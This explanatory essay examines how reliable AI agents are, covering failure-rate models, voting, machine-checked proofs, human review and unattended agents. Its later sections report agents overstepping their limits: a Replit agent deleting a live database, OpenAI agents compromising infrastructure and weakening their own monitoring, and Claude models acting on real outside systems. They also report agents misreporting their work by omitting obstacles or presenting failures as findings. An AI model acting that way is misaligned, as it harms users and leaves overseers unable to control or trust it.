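Repeating tasks can help show whether the risk of failure per minute changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute, since the agent faces two hours of risk either way. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of the average. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the risk falls during a task, and shorter if the risk rises.

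Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the five leading models in the older set, the equivalent task was less than twice as long. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later view. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

Zhao suggests another explanation, that the time a task takes a human may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. If an agent always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others, two successes are almost as likely as one, and the test gives the same result as it would if the risk were rising. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours partly fit this pattern, as does a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. If the risk were constant, the ordinary 50% horizon should be four times the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. In METR's data, it was only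 2.3 to 2.4 times that length.

Many failures on long tasks therefore probably happen because the task requires something the agent can't do, and fewer happen because of a chance error in one of many steps. A second try will often fail too, as it did for the best agent on GAIA.

People's success also falls more slowly than a half-life predicts. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so with a constant risk of failure they would have completed about 0.4% (2⁻⁸) of the 12-hour tasks. They completed more than 20%. Ord thinks people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He adds that the chart combines people of different skill, which alone could produce the slower fall.

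### How long does another nine take?

In Ord's model, when failures are rare, the failure rate on a task of fixed length is roughly inversely proportional to the time horizon. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes a horizon ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, each further nine takes about 14 months. At the seven-month pace that METR measured in 2025, it would take about 23 months, which is within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy remembered from Tesla.

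The estimate depends on the shape of the curve. METR's formula matches both horizons measured for Claude Mythos Preview if β is about 0.8. On that curve, an agent's horizon must become about 18 times longer for each further nine of reliability. That takes just over four doublings, or about 18 months.

The table shows how long it would take to reach each success rate on one-hour tasks, starting from that early version of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

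| Success on one-hour tasks | Half-life model | METR's formula with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 months | 18 months |
| 99.9% | 23 months | 36 months |
| 99.99% | 37 months | 53 months |

If the doubling continued, models would complete 99.99% of one-hour tasks by some point between mid-2029 and autumn 2030. Under the half-life model, they would then also complete half of the projects that take a person more than three years.

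Nobody has measured reliability at this level. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in 100 were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect agent could score no more than 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it measures, but it has only measured them up to 80%.

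## Can checking make an unreliable model dependable?

Checking can make a fallible model much more dependable if the check rarely misses the model's errors and takes much less effort than redoing the work. Software that checks mathematical proofs now comes close to meeting both conditions. In November 2026, such software took a day to confirm a proof that no person fully understands. Human reviewers often fall far short of these conditions. In an experiment published in October 2026, people working with an AI programming agent fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults in its code.

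### Ways to catch or contain errors

Developers can put several kinds of safeguard around a model and combine them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tries with voting | The model answers several times, and software picks the winner | The model may make the same mistake every time |
| Tests and proof checkers | Software runs the code or checks each step of the proof | A test covers only what its author thought of |
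| Retrieval | The model looks up sources before it answers | It can misreport a real source |
| A second model as reviewer | Another model looks for errors | Both models may miss the same ones |
| Abstention and handover | The model passes doubtful cases to a person, as Waymo's cars do | It may not recognize a doubtful case |
| Limits on actions | Software blocks large payments, for example | Smaller errors still get through |

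### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right. A verifier, which is anything that checks the output before someone uses it, catches 95% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. This is what happens to 1,000 answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 855 | 5 | 860 |
| Held back | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

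Five of the 860 released answers are wrong, or about 0.6%. The verifier adds about 1.2 nines of reliability, even though it makes mistakes too.

Someone has to deal with the 140 answers held back, but that is much less work than checking all 1,000. By the break-even rule, checking the other 860 at $5 each would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error cost more than about $860.

Software could also ask the model to try the rejected questions again. This works well if the model's mistakes are random. But if it always fails on the same 100 questions, every new attempt gives a wrong answer another 5% chance of getting past the verifier. With up to three attempts, wrong answers to about 14 of the 100 get through. If the software keeps trying until something passes, wrong answers to all 100 get through, and the error rate is back to 10%. It is safer to allow one or two retries and then hand the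 question to a person.

The verifier's alarms also become less informative as the model improves. If the model were right 99% of the time, the same verifier would hold back 495 right answers and 95 wrong ones out of every 10,000, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

### Why a second check may add little

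Suppose a second verifier with the same error rates checks the 860 released answers. If its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, it catches 95% of the remaining errors, and about 0.03% of the answers that pass both checks are wrong.

But the five wrong answers probably passed the first check because they look right, so a similar second verifier is likely to miss them too. If it catches half of them, the error rate falls only to 0.3%. If it catches none and still rejects 5% of the right answers, the error rate rises from 0.58% to 0.61%.

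Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model that checks another's work will therefore accept many wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes.

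Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of ten model judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* gives the same result:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

By this formula, 100 such judges would be worth only about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth five.

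Even a different kind of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and "decision models", which are cheaper and faster, grade work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and using the two kinds in sequence gained little. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders who set the standard.

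A check is likely to catch more mistakes if it works differently from the model. For example, running a program can reveal a mistake that ten models would miss when reading the code.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small model through the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models working alone had usually failed with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

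The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering. Each copy received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. Software collected answers until one led every other by three votes, then passed the new position to the next copy. The system made all the moves without an error.

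If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing the puzzle without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
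| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

In this case, each extra vote in the winning answer's lead makes an error about a thousand times less likely. The method needs at least three answers for every move, or more than 3 million in total.

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. In a trial, the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long or badly formatted answers were also more likely to be wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

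Splitting the task into single moves was essential. The given strategy allows only one correct next move, so software can compare votes by checking whether they match exactly. If each answer had to cover 10,000 moves, at one mistake per 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely right, and the voting would need an enormous number of answers before the right ones built a lead.

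Meyerson and colleagues also gave the models a plan. They concede that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models could carry out clear instructions, not devise a strategy. A lawyer who asks for a brief has no list of a million steps to give the model, and two good briefs won't match word for word. If the plan is wrong, voting on each step only makes the model follow it more accurately. In early experiments, the researchers had models split up large multiplications themselves, with promising results, but answers to multiplications, like those to the puzzle, are easy to compare.

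### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now check a model's work almost exactly. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker.

A check this accurate makes even a very unreliable model useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a 99% chance of including at least one correct proof, and the checker rejects the incorrect ones. If the attempts were instead checked by the verifier from the worked example, which misses 5% of errors, about 84% of those that passed would be wrong.

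Writing proofs in Lean used to take teams of volunteers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) how quickly this changed once AI could write the code. OpenAI wrote out its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, fully in Lean. A week earlier, Anthropic had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fortnow says "hardly caused a stir".

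On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

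Checkers can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that allowed a malicious program to make its kernel accept any statement, true or false. An outside checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. Using two checkers with unrelated bugs protects well against accidents, but less well against a person or model searching for a way past both.

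*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) treats such bugs as evidence that machine-checked proofs don't deserve their reputation. It mentions that the kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. It argues that anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the compiler, the operating system and the model that wrote the proof. The compiler and operating system do have to be trusted, though independent checkers reduce the risk. The model does not, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

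A more common problem is proving the wrong statement. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what the mathematician meant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions.

Reviewing a theorem's statement and definitions is usually much less work than reading its proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project with 1,945,081 lines of Lean, in which people review the definitions and theorem statements but don't try to read every line. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that same statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof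 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### When checking takes as long as the work

Legal, medical and research writing has no equivalent of the kernel. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case cited in a brief exists, but must read the judgment to see whether it supports the argument. To make sure the model didn't overlook a more important case, the lawyer may have to do the research again. A doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis may likewise have to work through the patient's history and test results from the beginning.

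Retrieval makes it even easier to check that a model's sources exist. But Fan and colleagues found that models with web search still often cite real sources that don't support their claims, and readers who check only that the sources exist will miss those errors.

People check less when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favorably. Explanations from the AI don't always help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

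A person's approval is therefore weakest evidence where a business may want it most, on long documents that would take hours to check properly.

### How well do people catch AI errors?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, which was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of tests in another two. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

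Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. At that rate, reviewers would catch about two of the five errors that got past the verifier in the worked example.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven people were advanced. Experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants averaged nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and less than six where they missed it.

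People were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers of good models may become less careful, because they see fewer failures that remind them to look closely.

Experts can miss errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

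| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to advice they think comes from AI but doesn't measure how often a real product misleads them.

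Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. So having a person decide the final answer doesn't guarantee a better one.

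Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before they saw the patient. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of specialists who hadn't received one, so they don't seem to have copied the chatbot. The trial doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

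### Better reviews and smaller losses

A clearer display is not enough to make people good reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read through an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

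Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's may help more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves before they received any advice, and they switched to follow wrong advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two groups. The task was very different from reading mammograms, so the order of the steps may not explain these low rates. This approach also saves reviewers little work, because they have to do the task themselves first.

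*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists cheaper measures, such as asking reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. The European Union's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk systems to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Awareness alone may achieve little. Dissanayake and colleagues warned their participants that the tests were incomplete, but most silent defects still got through. A company could instead plant known errors among the outputs to measure how many its reviewers catch, which might also keep them alert.

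When no affordable check catches enough errors, a company can still limit what each error costs. Software could stop a customer service agent from refunding more than $50 without approval, so that each unapproved mistake loses at most $50. If checking a refund costs $5, checking these small refunds saves money only when the model gets more than 1 in 10 wrong, so even a model that is right only 90% of the time could issue them unchecked. The company would also need a daily limit, because an agent that makes the same $50 mistake 1,000 times loses $50,000.

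## What happens when models work unattended?

Language models already work unattended for hours, mostly on jobs where someone can test or undo the result. They still fail often. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in November none of six leading models completed any of a set of real office tasks to the standard the employer expects of its staff. Some agents have also taken unauthorized actions, and more capable models don't necessarily do this less often.

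### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how its agents perform on the work its researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them. An AI classifier judges from the records whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the rate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Under Ord's half-life model, 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long. OpenAI's estimate of 35% is higher, which is further evidence that many failures depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

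The rates for different kinds of work support this. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) to those in OpenAI's summary. Some rows are broad categories that may overlap with narrower ones.

| Kind of work | Estimated success |
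|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The classifier behind these estimates is itself an AI system and may accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar reports that apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it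 if they now hand over harder ones.

In its September report, OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Knowing that a task succeeded is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent would have completed it alone.

Even so, the researchers rely heavily on their agents. In October the agents did about 46 hours of work per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days, which is more than anyone can follow step by step. By the middle of the month, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred help from the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

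An assistant that fails this often can still be worth using because it can save time on average. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, delegating saves an average of 0.46 × 180 − 20, or about 63 minutes per task. At 25% it saves 25 minutes, and below about 11% it loses time. These figures exclude the cost of computing, and they hold only if the check catches every failure and failed attempts do no damage.

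### Office work at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI held models to a higher standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave models work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to a model.

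In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that this score doesn't mean automation is 65% complete, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

An error can grow when nobody is checking a model's work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the final report might have believed the finding.

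Epoch published a second round three weeks later, with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among six models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may not review their own work reliably.

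If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the best model's shortfall fell from 35 percentage points to 18 between the two rounds. Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the headline result look worse for the models. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, no model will meet the standard on the tasks that remain.

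### Nearly right

A model can meet most of a task's requirements each time and still rarely complete the whole task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. To succeed at 82% of such tasks, it would need to meet each requirement about 98% of the time.

Artificial Analysis found a gap of this kind with AA-Briefcase, a set of projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, so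 a reviewer may need longer to find their mistakes.

Other studies of realistic work set the bar in different places, which explains much of the difference in their results.

| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, late 2025 | Minimally sufficient work | About 65% of tasks |
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | Every requirement met | 3% of tasks for the best model |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | At least as good as a paid professional's work | 15.8% of projects for the best model |
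| Epoch AI, November 2026 | The standard for its own staff | No tasks |

Fortune (2026) reports that when the MIT researchers required "superior" work, the chance of success never exceeded 50% for tasks of any length. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% by July 2026. A client who left that agent to work alone would still have received work worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

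### Where people already leave models alone

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it suggested that programmers give the model a job that would take a person a week, answer its questions about what they want, turn on "auto mode" and come back in the morning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Leaving the model unattended is fairly safe in programming because programmers can test the new code and return to the old version if it fails.

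A later model, Fable 5.2, worked for much longer. An Anthropic engineer asked it to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and for eight days it coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself that wrote, tested and reviewed code. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the result boots on a laptop, with working windows, file storage and a login screen. Booting doesn't show that the system is reliable enough to run a bank's payments. Nobody depended on it, so a failure would have wasted only time and computing power.

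At OpenAI, agents now provide much of the technical help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents answer such questions correctly only about 72% of the time, but a researcher who tries a wrong fix will usually find out quickly that it doesn't work.

People outside AI companies are delegating work to AI too. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed Americans surveyed said AI now handled at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor, though they may still check the results.

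The business professor Ethan Mollick ran an experiment that comes closer to unattended use. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues. Mollick was impressed, and writes that the model's remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

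That judgement rests on one person's trials. His limit of twenty minutes a month allows about six seconds per government, which would make errors hard to find. If the newsletter reported a project that didn't exist, a paying customer might be the first to notice.

### The Replit database

Mistakes are tolerable when someone can undo them, but the person in charge may be wrong about what an agent can reach. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

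The agent's claim about restoring the data was an ordinary error, the kind that becomes rarer as models improve. Deleting the database after an instruction to change nothing was overreach, an action outside what the user had authorized. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones. This separation keeps agents from destroying customers' live data, whether through error or overreach.

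### Why better models can still overreach

An agent can make fewer errors while overreaching more. Suppose 100 of its tasks run into an obstacle. In 90 of them the obstacle is a technical fault the agent should work around, and in the other 10 it is a rule the agent should obey. The table compares two agents that can't tell the faults from the rules.

| | Gets past 20% of obstacles | Gets past 90% of obstacles |
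|---|---|---|
| Tasks that fail because of a technical fault | 72 | 9 |
| Rules broken | 2 | 9 |

The second agent fails at far fewer tasks but breaks more than four times as many rules. A test that scores only completed tasks would rank it much higher than the first.

ShellBench tests agents on everyday work with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and scores their results and conduct separately. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. Even when they produced the correct result, they broke a requirement about 10% of the time, so a user who checked only the result would have missed the problem.

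Not all of these violations were overreach. In one task, agents overlooked a child's school pickup 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. The agent's software also made a large difference. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one setup and 38.1% in another, so a company can't assume a model will perform as well in the company's own software as it did in a test.

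### Unauthorized actions in 2026

The clearest cases of overreach come from AI companies' own disclosures. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It calls this the Hugging Face incident, named after a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October it described two other cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work.

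Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

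None of these agents failed for lack of ability. A weaker model would probably have been unable to do what they did.

Developers have tried to train this behavior away, with mixed results. When OpenAI launched *GPT-6 Astra*, it said the model was much better at understanding what users want and at restraining itself. OpenAI said it had tested this with an evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. But the UK AI Security Institute found the model more prone to unauthorized attacks than its predecessors.

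The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is just as divided. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model often goes beyond what it was asked to do. The same post quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave the model 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Users would want an unattended agent to ask first, and a more capable model can apparently learn to do so, at least in some kinds of work.

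In OpenAI's own alignment tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight will probably read its report first. If the report doesn't mention that a test kept failing, they have little reason to look for the problem.

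### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the longest public record of people using language models' output without checking it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. In 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting similar filings from around the world. The rate at which he found them rose from a few a month to a few a day. His database had 509 entries by early that November and has since passed 1,000.

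Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The number of these decisions has grown even though recent models rarely invent citations. Wider use is one likely reason, as with made-up references in scientific papers. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, which affects the count because a fake that nobody noticed isn't in the database.

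The table uses made-up numbers to show how the count could rise tenfold while the models improve.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with a language model | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that courts identify | 25% | 50% |
| Cases in the database | 50 | 500 |

The database shows that many people skip even the one-minute check that a case exists, although they have a strong reason to do it. It can't show how often a lawyer's model invents a case, because the actual numbers for the first four rows are unknown.

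### Failures without a count of uses

Nearly every list of AI incidents leaves out how many times the models were used, which AI companies rarely publish. Without that number, readers can't calculate how often the models fail. Waymo reports how many miles its cars drive as well as how often they crash, so readers can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The count of 183 crashes with injuries alone wouldn't show whether its cars were safer.

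By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. That count means little without a measure of how much work the agents did. According to OpenAI's figures, agent work per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. If incidents had grown fivefold over the same period, the rate per day of agent work would have more than halved. If OpenAI had also become better at detecting incidents, the true rate would have fallen even further.

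The total number of failures matters more than the failure rate to the people harmed. A company that halves its agents' failure rate and runs eleven times as many agents will still cause more than five times as many failures. But someone deciding whether to let an agent do a task unattended needs to know the failure rate for that kind of task.

Choosing the denominator is also harder for language models than for cars. One use could mean an answer, a task, a day of agent work or a single action, such as deleting a file. If an agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a task and makes one serious mistake in every 100 tasks, its failure rate is 1% per task but 0.001% per action. Both rates are correct, so a company could make its agent look more reliable by publishing only the second.

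A business can collect its own figures without waiting for AI companies to publish better ones. It can take a random sample of the tasks its agent reported as complete, check each one thoroughly, and record errors separately from unauthorized actions.

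## Where does the comparison with cars hold, and where does it fail?

Making language models reliable is easier than making self-driving cars reliable where someone can correct the model's work before it takes effect. The comparison holds much better for agents that act on their own, because they can do harm as quickly as a car and in many more kinds of situations. AI can also speed up AI research, whereas self-driving cars never sped up their own development. But faster research doesn't shorten every trial a system needs before it can run unsupervised.

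Patel raised most of the proposed differences with Karpathy in their October 2025 interview. Karpathy accepted several, but still called self-driving "a very nice analogy that you can borrow things from".

### Mistakes that someone can correct

A common explanation for the slow progress of self-driving cars is that their failures do too much harm. Patel illustrated this by saying that people make a driving mistake about every 400,000 miles, or seven years. A coding agent would be much harder to release if it also had to go seven years without a mistake. His two figures match only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

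Most of what language models write does no harm until someone uses it. A lawyer can delete a bad paragraph from a draft, but a car at 60 miles an hour travels 88 feet in the second after a wrong decision.

Karpathy replied that an agent writing commercial software could very easily break an important system once in seven years. Patel added that software that never stops writing code would get through seven years' work quickly. At 30 miles an hour, 400,000 miles is about 13,000 hours of driving. A thousand copies of an agent would do that many hours of work in about 13 hours, so if they made serious mistakes as rarely as Patel's driver, they would still make nearly two a day.

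Agents can also take actions that nobody can edit first. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, cites The Verge's report that Claude models gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted visa forms on a State Department website. Both happened during Anthropic's tests and internal use. The company responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. That protects the public from the tests, but a customer's agent may need the internet to do its job.

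Correcting mistakes takes time even when it is possible. The same digest mentions a study in which human review cancelled out the efficiency gains from coding agents: teams produced more code but no more finished software. A company that reviews everything can prevent most of the harm, but it still depends on human reviewers, just as a self-driving car company would if it kept a safety driver in every car.

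### Common sense from general training

Patel also argued that car makers spent much of their time on problems that general training now solves. They had to build software that recognized objects reliably and responded sensibly to slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. A language model already has some understanding of what the person wants. Introducing it to a new profession might therefore be like taking a current self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

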